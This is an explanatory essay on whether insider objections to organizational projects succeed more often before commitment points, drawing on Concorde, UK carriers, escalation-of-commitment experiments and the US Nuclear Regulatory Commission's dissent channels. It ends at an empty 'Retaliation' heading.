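# When insiders object to a project: does objecting before the organization commits work better?

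## What makes an objection early or late

An insider objection is a request by someone who works for an organization, or formally advises it, that the organization stop, delay or change one of its own projects. Scientists have made such requests about nuclear weapons, engineers about rockets and airliners, and technology staff about military contracts and AI models. Insider objection overlaps with whistleblowing, which Near and Miceli (1985) defined as disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act (quoted in *The Sound of Silence*, Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada). It also includes objections that aren't whistleblowing, such as an engineer telling a manager that a lawful project is a bad idea.

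Early objections seem likely to work better than late ones, because an organization that drops a project at the start loses only some planning work, while later it has money, contracts and its reputation tied up in the project. But "early" can mean several things, and in practice an objection can be early in one sense and late in another.

### From proposal to release

Suppose a company wants to build a new machine. Someone writes a proposal, and a small team studies whether the idea can work. Management approves a budget. The company signs contracts with suppliers and perhaps with a first customer, then publicly announces the machine and its release date. Staff work towards that date, and the machine goes on sale. After that, an objector can only ask the company to repair or withdraw it.

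A commitment point is any dated step along this path that makes stopping harder. Some steps add to the sunk cost, which is the money, time or effort that the company cannot recover. Others add to the exit cost, which is what the company must pay or give up if it stops, such as contract penalties or its reputation. A budget approval may add little to either on the day it is given, while signing a contract can create a large exit cost before anyone has spent much.

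Some organizations put their commitment points in writing. Under NASA's (2024) rules for space flight projects, a team first works on "formulation" (feasibility, early designs, cost estimates). A senior official then approves the project for "implementation", which commits the official to a cost plan spread over time. NASA guidance also requires any project costing more than $250 million over its life to set a baseline at this point, in line with what the agency reports to Congress and the public. According to NASA training slides, the boundaries between phases are points to continue, redo the work or terminate, and mature systems are harder to change.

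An organization may commit to a project before it formally approves it, so an objection raised before approval can still be late. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways, a freight line from the port of Rotterdam and a high-speed passenger line. The formal decision to build both came in 1996, but the paper places the real decision in 1992, when the government opened a planning procedure for each line. An official inquiry into the freight line found that this step made the project harder to reverse, "exactly as the Cabinet had intended". A commission examined whether the country needed the freight line at all in 1994, which was two years before the formal decision but, by the paper's dating, two years after the real one.

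Dating the real decision to go ahead with a project takes judgement, because people make it informally and it is easy to assume the decision was final because nobody later reversed it. Cantarelli and colleagues call withdrawal impossible after 1992, but they also write that the government could still have reconsidered before construction began.

### Time, money and promises

The lateness of an objection can be measured in at least three ways: by the time since the project began, the share of the money spent, or the promises made to others. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, shows how much these measures can differ. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) traces how the agreement between the two governments grew as it was drafted. In July 1962 it covered only further feasibility studies, for which the British Treasury had set a limit of £50,000. By early November it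 covered designing an aircraft, and the treaty that the governments signed on 29 November covered producing one as well. A minister later confirmed to the British Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

A new Labour government took office in October 1964 and wanted to cancel the aircraft. By the end of that month British contractors had spent about £7½ million, according to Hansard (1964). The latest estimate for development, given in Hansard (1967), was £280 million, to be split equally with France. Although only about a twentieth of Britain's half had been spent, the government's law officers advised that France would win if it sued, and that damages might come to about £200 million. The treaty set no payment for termination, as the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament in Hansard (1964), but under a general legal principle a party that breaks a treaty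 must make good the other side's losses. *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the negotiations, reports the argument of the time that cancellation would probably cost more than carrying on.

The government gave way over Concorde in January 1965. In April it cancelled the TSR2, a British strike aircraft that was further advanced but involved no treaty partner. The contrast suggests that promises bind more tightly than spending, though Jenkins offered other explanations at a seminar whose record Owen edited. He thought the government had wrecked its chances by announcing its wishes before consulting the French, and that a confidential approach could almost certainly have arranged "a quiet funeral". He also thought that scrapping Concorde and three military aircraft within six months would have gone too far. Handel Davies, an official who sounded out his French counterpart, had no doubt that French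 officials were ready to go to court. Britain never tested the threat, so the cost of withdrawing remains unknown.

### What can come of an objection

An organization may respond to an objection by stopping the project, delaying it or changing it. A pause, meaning a temporary halt to a stated activity, counts as a delay. If the organization takes notice but carries on as before, the outcome is "recorded only". If there is no sign that anyone with authority considered the objection, it is "ignored". The *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde, June 1964*, held by the National Archives, put doubts about the aircraft's cost and usefulness to Douglas-Home. The doubts count as "recorded only" because his Cabinet agreed that month that withdrawal was not politically practicable and that it would review the project again later in the year.

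The scale measures what happened and not who caused it. A project may stop soon after an objection because the money ran out.

### When finishing is the right answer

Suppose a project will cost 100 and management expects it to return 120. An insider then shows that it will return only 80. If the company has spent nothing, it should cancel the project, since it would be paying 100 to get 80.

If the same proof arrives after the company has spent 30, that money is gone whether or not it finishes. Finishing costs another 70 and returns 80, so it leaves the company 10 better off than stopping, though never starting would have been better still. Finishing becomes the better choice once the company has spent more than 20, because the remaining cost is then less than 80.

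A cancellation penalty makes that point come earlier. If stopping costs 10, the company should finish once it has spent more than 10, because finishing would then lose it less than stopping. In general, the threshold is the total cost minus the revised return minus the penalty. With a penalty above 20, finishing is the better choice even before the company has spent anything.

| Spent so far | Still to pay | Gain or loss from finishing | Better choice with no penalty | Better choice with a penalty of 10 |
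|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −20 | Stop | Stop |
| 10 | 90 | −10 | Stop | Either |
| 15 | 85 | −5 | Stop | Finish |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | Either | Finish |
| 30 | 70 | +10 | Finish | Finish |

A late objection can therefore fail even when management is unbiased. Past spending matters here only because it has reduced the cost of finishing the project. In the sunk-cost effect, by contrast, people are more willing to continue because of what they have already spent, and in the completion effect, they are more willing because the end is near.

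Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a chosen course after evidence that it is going badly. Researchers have often blamed it on errors of judgement. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a simulation that produced escalation without any decision error. In *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, Bowen and Radzicki (1991) proposed that the choice may depend on the expected benefits and costs of completing the project and of stopping it. An outsider who sees only that a company kept spending after a warning cannot tell which explanation applies.

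The arithmetic assumes that the remaining cost is known, but on troubled projects it tends to grow. Officials estimated Concorde's development cost at £150–170 million in November 1962 and at £500 million, including a contingency, by March 1967. If the total cost in the example rises from 100 to 130, the threshold without a penalty moves from 20 spent to 50. Someone who can show that the remaining work will cost more than management believes may therefore have a good case long after a colleague who can show only disappointing sales no longer does.

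Britain's aircraft carriers are a real example of this calculation. The Ministry of Defence signed the contract for two ships in July 2008, and two years later a new government looked for savings. According to ministry figures in the National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2011), cancelling the second ship would have avoided £1 billion of spending but triggered £800 million of liabilities, saving only £200 million. Much of that liability came from an agreement that guaranteed work to the shipbuilder BAE Systems. Cancelling both ships would have avoided £3.6 billion of spending and triggered £2.4 billion of liabilities, saving £1.2 billion.

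The timing of the costs and savings made cancellation even harder. A senior group in the ministry, expecting deeper cuts than eventually came, agreed that on military grounds it would rather lose both carriers than the amphibious forces or many more destroyers and frigates. It still recommended building both carriers. One option, cancelling the ships and delaying the purchase of their aircraft, would have saved £6.3 billion over ten years but cost an extra £2.4 billion in the first year. The group also feared that the warship industry would collapse.

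Figures for exit costs need checking, because they often come from people with a stake in the answer. The Prime Minister told Parliament in October 2010 that cancelling the second carrier would cost more than building it, and cited written confirmation from BAE Systems. Hodge (2011), who headed Parliament's spending watchdog, replied in *Statement from PAC Chair on NAO report on Aircraft Carriers* that the auditors had found otherwise. But the ministry had concluded that ordering other ships to keep the yards busy would cost more than cancellation saved, so the comparison depended largely on whether one counted the replacement work.

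This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the finished product in the example would do 50 of damage to people who cannot make the company pay. If that damage is counted, finishing brings in 30 instead of 80, and it becomes worthwhile only after the company has spent 70. When the company has spent between 20 and 70, it gains by finishing, but the world as a whole loses. An objector who raises that kind of harm late is asking management to act against the organization's own financial interest.

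### Putting the claim to the test

If objecting before the organization commits works better, then among objections that have similarly strong evidence and ask for similarly large concessions, those made before a given commitment point should stop, delay or change the project more often than those made after it. If the commitment itself matters, the success rate should also drop at that point, not just decline gradually over time.

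Early objections also fail. In June 1961, 17 months before the Concorde treaty, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Selwyn Lloyd, proposed to the Cabinet that he announce that the project would be abandoned. His statement to Parliament in July did not mention it. In 1962 a Treasury minister, Henry Brooke, told a Cabinet committee that he did not think the aircraft was commercially viable. According to an official whose recollections appear in Owen, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone".

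Macmillan's resolve shows why any such case is hard to interpret. Leaders who badly want a project tend to commit to it quickly, sometimes to shut critics out, as the Dutch Cabinet did. When later objections fail, the cause may be the commitment or the leaders' determination that led to it.

Counting cases will not show whether early objections work better, because projects that stop early leave few records. Suppose 100 people each object early to a different project, and half of them stop it. If a historian can find papers from a tenth of the abandoned projects and half of the continued ones, the historian will find 5 successes and 25 failures, and will put the success rate at a sixth instead of a half. Records of late objections are biased too, because investigators of a crash look for warnings that managers dismissed, while a late warning that worked, or one that proved groundless, may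 leave only a few emails.

Even large public projects can have gaps in their records at the point of decision. The Cabinet Office at first refused to show auditors its papers on the aircraft carriers. After it agreed, the National Audit Office's supplementary *Carrier Strike* report (November 2011) found that the minutes of the last key meeting recorded no firm conclusion and that no later minutes recorded the decision. Officials explained that ministers had made the decision while drafts were circulating within government.

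Early and late objections also often differ in their evidence and in what they ask for. An early objector usually has a forecast and often wants the whole project dropped, while a late one may have test results and want only a week's delay, which is much easier to grant. Judging a case fairly requires knowing what money and promises the organization had already committed, who objected and when, exactly what they asked for, and what happened next, from the project being stopped to the objection being ignored. It also requires considering what else could explain the outcome, such as a change of government, a shortage of money or a leader who had already decided.

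## Experiments on why people continue projects

Experiments can separate the effect of commitment from the effect of leaders' determination, which is rarely possible with case histories because the leaders may have wanted the project all along. A researcher randomly chooses which participants have already spent money or made the first choice, gives everyone the same bad news, and asks whether they would continue. If the committed participants are more willing to continue, determination can't be the reason, because the groups were assigned at random.

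### Responsibility for the first choice

Research on escalation of commitment began with Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 University of Illinois students played the financial officer of a struggling company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either returned to profit or lost even more while the unfunded division recovered. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

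Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. Staw thought they were justifying their earlier choice, since moving the money elsewhere would have meant admitting a mistake. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) gives the original effect of responsibility as 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), which is about a medium effect by convention.

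If Staw was right, an objector should expect the most resistance from whoever approved the project, and might do better to wait for that person's successor. Replications have only partly supported the finding. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the task online with 400 adults. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants put into the division that had received the first investment.

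| Results of the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million | $2.47 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million | $1.42 million |

Participants again gave more to a division they had chosen. But the gap was wider after good results than after bad ones, which looks more like attachment to one's own choice than reluctance to admit failure. Participants also gave less after bad results, even when they had chosen the division themselves, whereas Staw's students had given more in that case.

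Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. However, they dropped a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice, reasoning that explaining a choice also makes people remember it better. Managers who approve real projects usually have to justify them in writing, and doing this may be part of what makes them feel responsible.

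### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. A second group read that the company had not started such a project and that an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million on one, with the rival's better plane already on sale. Of these 60 students, 10 (17%) agreed to spend the money.

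Arkes and Blumer saw that the comparison might be flawed because the first group's money would complete a $10 million plane, while the second group's would buy a $1 million plane, which sounds like a worse product. They therefore raised the cost of the new plane to $10 million and asked another 60 students, of whom 10 again agreed. But these students had to pay $10 million for something the first group could finish for $1 million, so neither comparison keeps both the product and the remaining cost equal. Some of the 85% may simply have thought that the last $1 million was a small price for a whole aircraft, even a second-rate one.

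Past spending was also associated with more optimism. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already spent money and 34% among those who hadn't. It isn't clear whether optimism made people continue or deciding to continue made them optimistic. Someone who raises a pessimistic forecast late in a project may face colleagues who have become more optimistic about it.

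People advising on someone else's money also showed the effect. In a version about a fictional company called Acme, 64% of 58 students recommended finishing the plane, but only 2 of 37 recommended starting it. Among students who imagined themselves as president, 85% chose to finish it, which suggests that a personal stake strengthens the effect. In a different test, paying personally made little difference. Students imagined holding tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and expecting to enjoy the cheaper trip more. When they had paid for both, 54% chose the expensive one, compared with 51% when both were prizes.

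Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment with real money, selling season tickets to a university theatre at $15 or at a random discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not reliably differ. The study covered only 54 people, and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one. It also concerned the use of something already paid for, so continuing cost no more money.

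Arkes and Blumer explained the effect with prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which holds that each further loss hurts less than the one before and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain feels as big as its square root and a loss feels twice as big as its square root. A manager who has spent $9 million can stop, which feels like −6, or spend another $1 million for a chance of earning $10 million and breaking even. Failing would feel like −6.3, hardly worse than stopping, so the manager goes on if the chance of success is above about 5%. Someone who has spent nothing and gets the same offer could lose $1 million, which feels like −2, or gain a net $9 million, which feels like +3, and so needs a chance above 40%.

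On financial grounds alone, the extra $1 million is worth spending if the chance of success is above 10%. So the manager who continues at 7% is wasting money, and the newcomer who declines at 30% is turning down a good investment. The same psychology that leads people to reject sound objections late in a project could also lead them to accept unsound ones early on.

Arkes and Blumer also thought that people continue projects to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $5 and one for $3, and to say which they would eat if they had to throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three later studies of this idea by Arkes with 659 people. They found the effect in a scenario about a tent project, but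 at less than half its original size. They found no support for it in a scenario about a tax program.

### Close to the end

The story of the radar-proof plane does not separate the effect of money spent from the effect of progress, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually about 90% finished. Garland's *Throwing Good Money after Bad* (1990) has the same problem. It found that willingness to put more money into a research project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent, but participants could reasonably assume that the work had advanced along with the spending.

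Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied money spent and nearness to completion separately, so a project could be far from finished with most of its budget spent, or nearly finished after little spending. Nearness to completion strongly affected whether people wanted to continue, and money spent did not. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), they proposed that finishing the project gradually replaces people's original goal, such as making a profit. Moon (2001), in *Looking Forward and Looking Back*, also varied spending and completion separately but found that both made people more willing to continue. Researchers therefore agree more about the effect of completion than about the effect of money alone.

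This difference affects when to object. If people continue because of the money already spent, a project that has spent its budget may be hard to stop even if the work has barely begun. If they continue because the end is near, that project may still be easy to stop, while a cheap one that is a week from release may not be. An AI model, a software product, a report or a law can reach its last week with almost no spending still to come.

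Some of the completion effect is probably sensible, since a nearly finished project costs less to complete, as in the earlier worked example. Being further along also doesn't always prevent cancellation. Britain cancelled the TSR2 but continued Concorde, which was less advanced.

### How strong the effects are

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) pooled 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large average effect, which was larger for information technology projects than for others. A later meta-analysis of 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013 found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The average was 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project, which means that a typical participant with money already spent was more willing to continue than about two-thirds of participants with none spent. It was 0.58 for decisions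 about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, but this difference could be due to chance.

The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, by more than chance would produce. The figure of 0.44 includes experiments where spending and completion rose together, so the effect of money alone may be smaller. The effect of a past purchase seems to fade with time, whereas the effect in projects was stronger when a long time separated the first decision from the later one. This fits the idea that objecting gets harder as a project ages, although older projects have usually absorbed more money and work as well.

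Escalation also has several causes. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in the meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, examined influences ranging from protecting one's image to conflicts of interest between managers and owners. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* uses this variety to argue that greater awareness of the sunk cost bias would not prevent every case attributed to it. A manager who continues a doomed project because cancelling it would end their career has made no reasoning error, so explaining sunk costs to them won't help.

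Several careful studies found little or no sunk-cost effect. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they paid to travel to an island and then decided how long to dig there for treasure. A sunk-cost effect would have made players stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but the effect was small and erratic. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purifier door to door in Zambia. They first asked whether a household would buy at a certain price, then gave many buyers a surprise discount, so households that had agreed to the same price ended up paying different amounts. Those who paid more did not consistently use the product more.

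Both studies involved real money or real use, whereas most sunk-cost experiments ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) compared the two approaches, and according to Białek and colleagues, participants showed the usual effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse effect in real decisions. However, Białek and colleagues count a 2021 paper by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell as a successful replication of the sunk-cost effect. On balance, the effect looks real but modest, and it depends heavily on the setting.

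McAfee and colleagues (2007), quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, point out that what a team has already spent can also be evidence of how much more it will need. Suppose a prize lies in one of ten boxes and each costs the same to open. The first box has a one in ten chance of holding the prize, but after eight empty boxes the ninth has a one in two chance, so the searcher has more reason to continue than at the start. Drilling for oil can work the other way, since each dry well makes it less likely that there is oil. McAfee and colleagues show that past investment is irrelevant only when the chance of success at each step never changes.

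Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) studied experienced oil geologists and found no sunk-cost effect. The geologists treated dry wells as evidence that the field was poor, not just as money spent. This suggests that late objectors have a better argument than telling managers to ignore past spending. They can ask what the managers have learned from it, and whether the next stage now seems more or less likely to succeed than it did at the beginning.

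Continuing can bring social rewards too. In preregistered experiments, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated their commitment than to those who had not. This trust was partly deserved, because in a further experiment people who had escalated later returned 15% more money to others. A manager who drops a project after promising to finish it may therefore damage their reputation.

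### What reduces escalation

Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to help. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered the concept that term. About a third chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as psychology students who had never taken economics. The meta-analysis of 100 results also found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economic decisions, though it included few experienced professionals.

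Changing the conditions of a decision looks more promising than changing the person who makes it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of getting people to move money out of a losing course of action. People escalated less when a minimum target was set in advance and missing it would lead to a change of policy, when failure was made less threatening to them, and when they were judged on how they reached their decision instead of how it turned out.

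The finding about how to judge people has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and classes it as failed. They followed the original materials as closely as they could, found no effect, and ran a second experiment that held people more strongly accountable. They tested accountability, not the advice about setting targets in advance.

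Research on budgets gives the targets some indirect support. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people who had set themselves a budget tended to stop when they reached it, sometimes even when continuing would have been worthwhile. A limit can counter escalation, but it can also end some good projects. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly abandoning a promising project affected escalation in the next project differently from wrongly persisting with a failing one.

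An early objector who lacks the evidence to stop a project could ask for a target instead. Management gives up little by agreeing, because it expects the project to meet the target. A later objector can then point to a rule that the organization adopted. Conditional pause commitments by AI developers use the same idea. But whoever sets a target can usually revise it, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when the project is about to miss it.

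Another remedy, which follows from Staw's account of responsibility, is to let someone new decide whether to continue. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested in two experiments whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the outcome as mixed. If people favour their own choices only slightly, as the replications of Staw suggest, replacing the decision-maker is unlikely to change much.

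People may also work around such rules. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from escalating their commitment to bad loans. Some officers evaded the new procedure, but results still seem to have improved overall.

### Imaginary projects and real objections

Almost none of these experiments includes someone who objects. Participants read on a sheet of paper that a rival's plane is better or that a division is losing money, and they have no reason to doubt it. In an organization, the bad news comes from a colleague, who may be wrong or have a grudge, and other colleagues may disagree. A smaller group of experiments includes someone who gives a warning, and these are more relevant to when managers listen.

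The participants are mostly students who decide alone, in a few minutes, about fictional companies. They have signed no contracts and made no public promises, so the experiments leave out much of the exit cost, which mattered more than past spending when Britain tried to leave Concorde. The experiments may understate how much harder a real project becomes to stop, even if they overstate the effect of sunk costs.

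Escalation research applies least to projects that succeed commercially while endangering other people. It studies projects where the evidence against continuing is that the organization will lose money, whereas an engineer may object that a profitable product could kill its users. Prospect theory's account of people gambling to recover a loss does not apply there, because the company has no loss to recover. The completion effect could still operate, since people may want to finish a profitable project as much as a failing one. Attachment to one's own choice could also operate, and in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues it was strongest when the first investment had gone well. But participants in that study divided money between two harmless divisions and were not asked to give up a success to protect other people.

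## Whether managers listen more before a decision than after

The laboratory experiments that come closest to testing the timing of an objection measured how people rated the speaker's job performance, not whether the project changed. In the three experiments in *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior* (2012), Whiting and colleagues asked people to rate an employee who had recommended a change at work. Across the experiments, they varied when the employee spoke, the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the employee offered a solution, whether the message was positive or negative in tone, and whether the organization's norms favoured speaking up or keeping quiet.

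Their abstract reports that at least one factor about the speaker, one about the message and one about the context affected the ratings. The context factors were timing and norms, so either or both could have had the effect. Most effects worked indirectly, by changing how much the raters liked the employee, whether they thought the employee meant to help others, or whether the recommendation seemed constructive.

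Managers who rate an objector well don't necessarily act on the objection. A manager may admire a colleague for warning early and still launch on schedule, or may stop a project because of a late objection while resenting the person who raised it. A prospective objector can therefore learn more from these ratings about the risk to their career than about their chance of changing the project.

Studies that do measure whether managers accept employees' suggestions have a related weakness. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews research on what happens after employees speak up. The manager's "endorsement" is one of the most studied outcomes, but researchers have used that word for many different responses. A manager who endorses a warning might stop the project or might only agree that it was a good point, which would count as "recorded only" on the scale used here. Nieberle and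 Fladerer also cite an earlier argument that pointing out harm, as most insider objections do, is riskier than proposing an improvement, because it can make listeners defensive and hide the speaker's good intentions.

### Whose warnings managers ignore

The deaf effect is a decision-maker's failure to heed reported bad news about a project. Keil and Robey introduced the term in 2001, after studying auditors of computer projects who had reported major problems and found their organizations unresponsive. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes two experiments on why this happens.

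Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) varied the credibility of an auditor who reported bad news about a failing project. People found the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who found it more relevant were more likely to stop the project.

In the second, 105 undergraduates each played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. Management was pressing to launch the new system, and the student had to decide whether to launch it or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting on projects was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant students found the report, as did their own perception of the risk. Students who found the report relevant were more willing to hold the system. Their perception of the risk and their general appetite for risk also influenced the decision directly, and both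 depended partly on their confidence in their own abilities.

The link between relevance and the decision is weaker evidence than the effect of credibility, because Cuellar assigned the reporter's credibility but only measured how relevant students found the report. Some students may have first decided to launch and then dismissed the report to justify their choice.

Neither experiment varied the timing of the objection. Every student in the second one heard the bad news when the system was ready to launch, so the results can't show whether the same report would have been more persuasive months earlier. They do suggest that early objectors are at a disadvantage, because they often have only a forecast and may seem less credible than a colleague with failed test results. Someone whose job includes reviewing the project may overcome part of that disadvantage.

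Managers may also hear bad news late because staff held it back. According to Cuellar, most research on communication in failing projects is about people who don't report problems, and much less is about managers who don't listen. If staff wait until a problem is undeniable, late objections will tend to have better evidence behind them. Comparing early and late objections will then make waiting look more effective than it would be for someone who had the same evidence earlier.

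### A regulator with an early and a late channel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has separate formal procedures for objecting before and after a decision. Staff file a "non-concurrence" against a draft document circulating for approval, and a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already established (Harrison 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*). The agency commits itself on the date it issues the document, so it has written objections from both before and after commitment, which few organizations have.

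Under the NRC (2020) directive on non-concurrence, an employee must normally try to settle the disagreement informally first. The formal process can begin only once the draft is circulating for concurrence, meaning sign-off by the people responsible for it. The employee then fills in a form with reasons and proposed alternatives, normally within five working days of saying they intend to object. The employee's supervisor can add comments. A coordinator consults the people involved and writes an evaluation if the employee wants one. A senior manager, usually one level above the person who will sign the document, decides what to do about the objection.

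The document normally has to wait for that decision. If someone must sign it sooner, they have to consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. Under the directive, managers are to adjust the schedule where necessary and not hold the objector responsible for the delay. The directive also bases the timetable on the document's due date, so an objector still has a deadline.

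Objectors had a weaker position when the process was new. The agency introduced it in November 2006. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes a version in which the person due to sign the document also ruled on the objection. The auditors interviewed 43 people who had taken part in cases, 17 of whom had filed one, and found that 70% misunderstood their rights or duties. Some objectors, for example, did not know they could simply ask to have their names taken off the document.

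Even this early channel opens only when a draft circulates. By then, colleagues have chosen an approach and may regard the matter as settled. An employee who objects while they are still choosing has to rely on informal discussion or the agency's open-door policy, which lets staff request a meeting with any manager.

An employee who files a differing professional opinion gets a more elaborate review. A panel of at least three people, one of whom the employee can nominate, examines the issue, according to *NRC’s Decision Making*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that monitors the agency. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations. In a 2017 case, one or more employees challenged an approval the agency had already given to a plant's owner. The panel reported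 on 5 June, and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation decided the case on 28 June.

The table compares the two channels as they stood before a reform in March 2026.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A draft awaiting sign-off | An established position |
| Who can file | Mainly employees who worked on or reviewed the draft | Any employee or contractor |
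| Anonymous filing | No | Yes |
| Who examines it | A coordinator | A panel, normally of at least three |
| Who decides | Usually the senior manager above the signer | An office director or regional administrator |

The channels therefore differ in much more than timing. If late objectors did better, the reason might be the panel or the seniority of the person deciding. The late channel also receives some disputes that the early one failed to settle, because an employee who loses a non-concurrence can raise the same point again as a differing professional opinion once the document is out.

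### What users of the two channels reported

The early channel did badly in a 2013 survey by the Office of Enforcement. Only 32% of the employees who answered about their own non-concurrences said their views were fully considered before a decision was made, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*. The NRC (2014) gave a more positive account of its own process, writing that employees saw it as a way to be "heard, understood and responded to", although some users felt that final decisions did not reflect their views.

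Users of the late channel seemed much happier. In a later post, the NRC said that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and that it had issued 24 decisions. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and eight said they had been understood and treated fairly. Seven said their views were fully considered, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision.

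At face value, these figures suggest that managers listen more after a decision (seven out of nine, or 78%) than before it (32%), the opposite of what the claim predicts. Government Executive does not say how many non-concurrence users replied, but a figure of 32% requires at least 19 people, six of whom would have said yes. If both groups were random samples, a gap as large as the one between six out of 19 and seven out of nine would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so chance is not the main problem with this comparison.

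But they were not random samples. The agency surveyed only those filers of differing professional opinions who had stayed, and people who felt ignored may have been more likely to leave. If the 24 decisions involved 24 different people, the true share who felt that the agency had fully considered their views could be anywhere from 29% to 92%. The low end, seven out of 24, assumes that everyone who did not answer felt that the agency had not fully considered their views, and it is slightly below the figure for non-concurrence. The high end, 22 out of 24, assumes that they all felt it had.

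The two groups also answered different questions. Non-concurrence users said whether their views were considered *before* a decision. The other group judged a review that took place after the agency had adopted its position, so an employee could truthfully call the review thorough even if nobody had listened before the original decision.

Whether objectors feel heard can also depend little on whether they win. An objector may be more satisfied with a panel that spends months on an objection and then rejects it than with a busy manager who makes half the requested changes and explains nothing. The two groups also objected to different things. A non-concurrence can concern any draft in the sign-off process, including administrative ones, while a differing professional opinion concerns an established position related to the agency's mission.

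### How many decisions changed

A count of changed decisions would be much better evidence than satisfaction. The agency assessed both channels in 2014 and again in 2018, and Harrison used these assessments when he led a project to improve the channels. He collected more than 400 concerns from documents, interviews and written comments, then checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The data confirmed that cases took too long. The systems had no data to confirm or refute the other concerns, including whether reviewers were objective and whether they reviewed objections well enough.

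Harrison's interviews help explain why nobody had prioritized such a count. Most interviewees agreed that the agency would keep both channels even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. They also agreed that the number of cases was a poor measure of success, since it could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They preferred to judge the channels by how well participants had followed the agency's values.

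Researchers could attempt a count for non-concurrences. The 2020 directive requires the agency to keep every form and to record one of five results on its cover:

- the employee concurred in the end
- the employee accepted some of the changes but still objected
- the employee continued to object
- the employee asked to discontinue the process
- the agency withdrew the document

These results would still need checking against the documents, because an employee may concur after managers rewrote the draft or after they explained why it was right, and the agency may withdraw a document for reasons unrelated to the objection. Older records may also be incomplete. In 2010, the inspector general's auditors found that staff tracked and kept the forms inconsistently.

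Even a complete count of non-concurrences would miss most early objections. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and expects staff to settle most disagreements by talking to each other. Harrison's interviewees thought it impossible to measure how often that happens. If an engineer persuades a colleague to correct a calculation before the draft circulates, nobody files a form. Staff turn to non-concurrence when such conversations have failed, so its success rate would probably understate how well early objections work.

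### Retaliation

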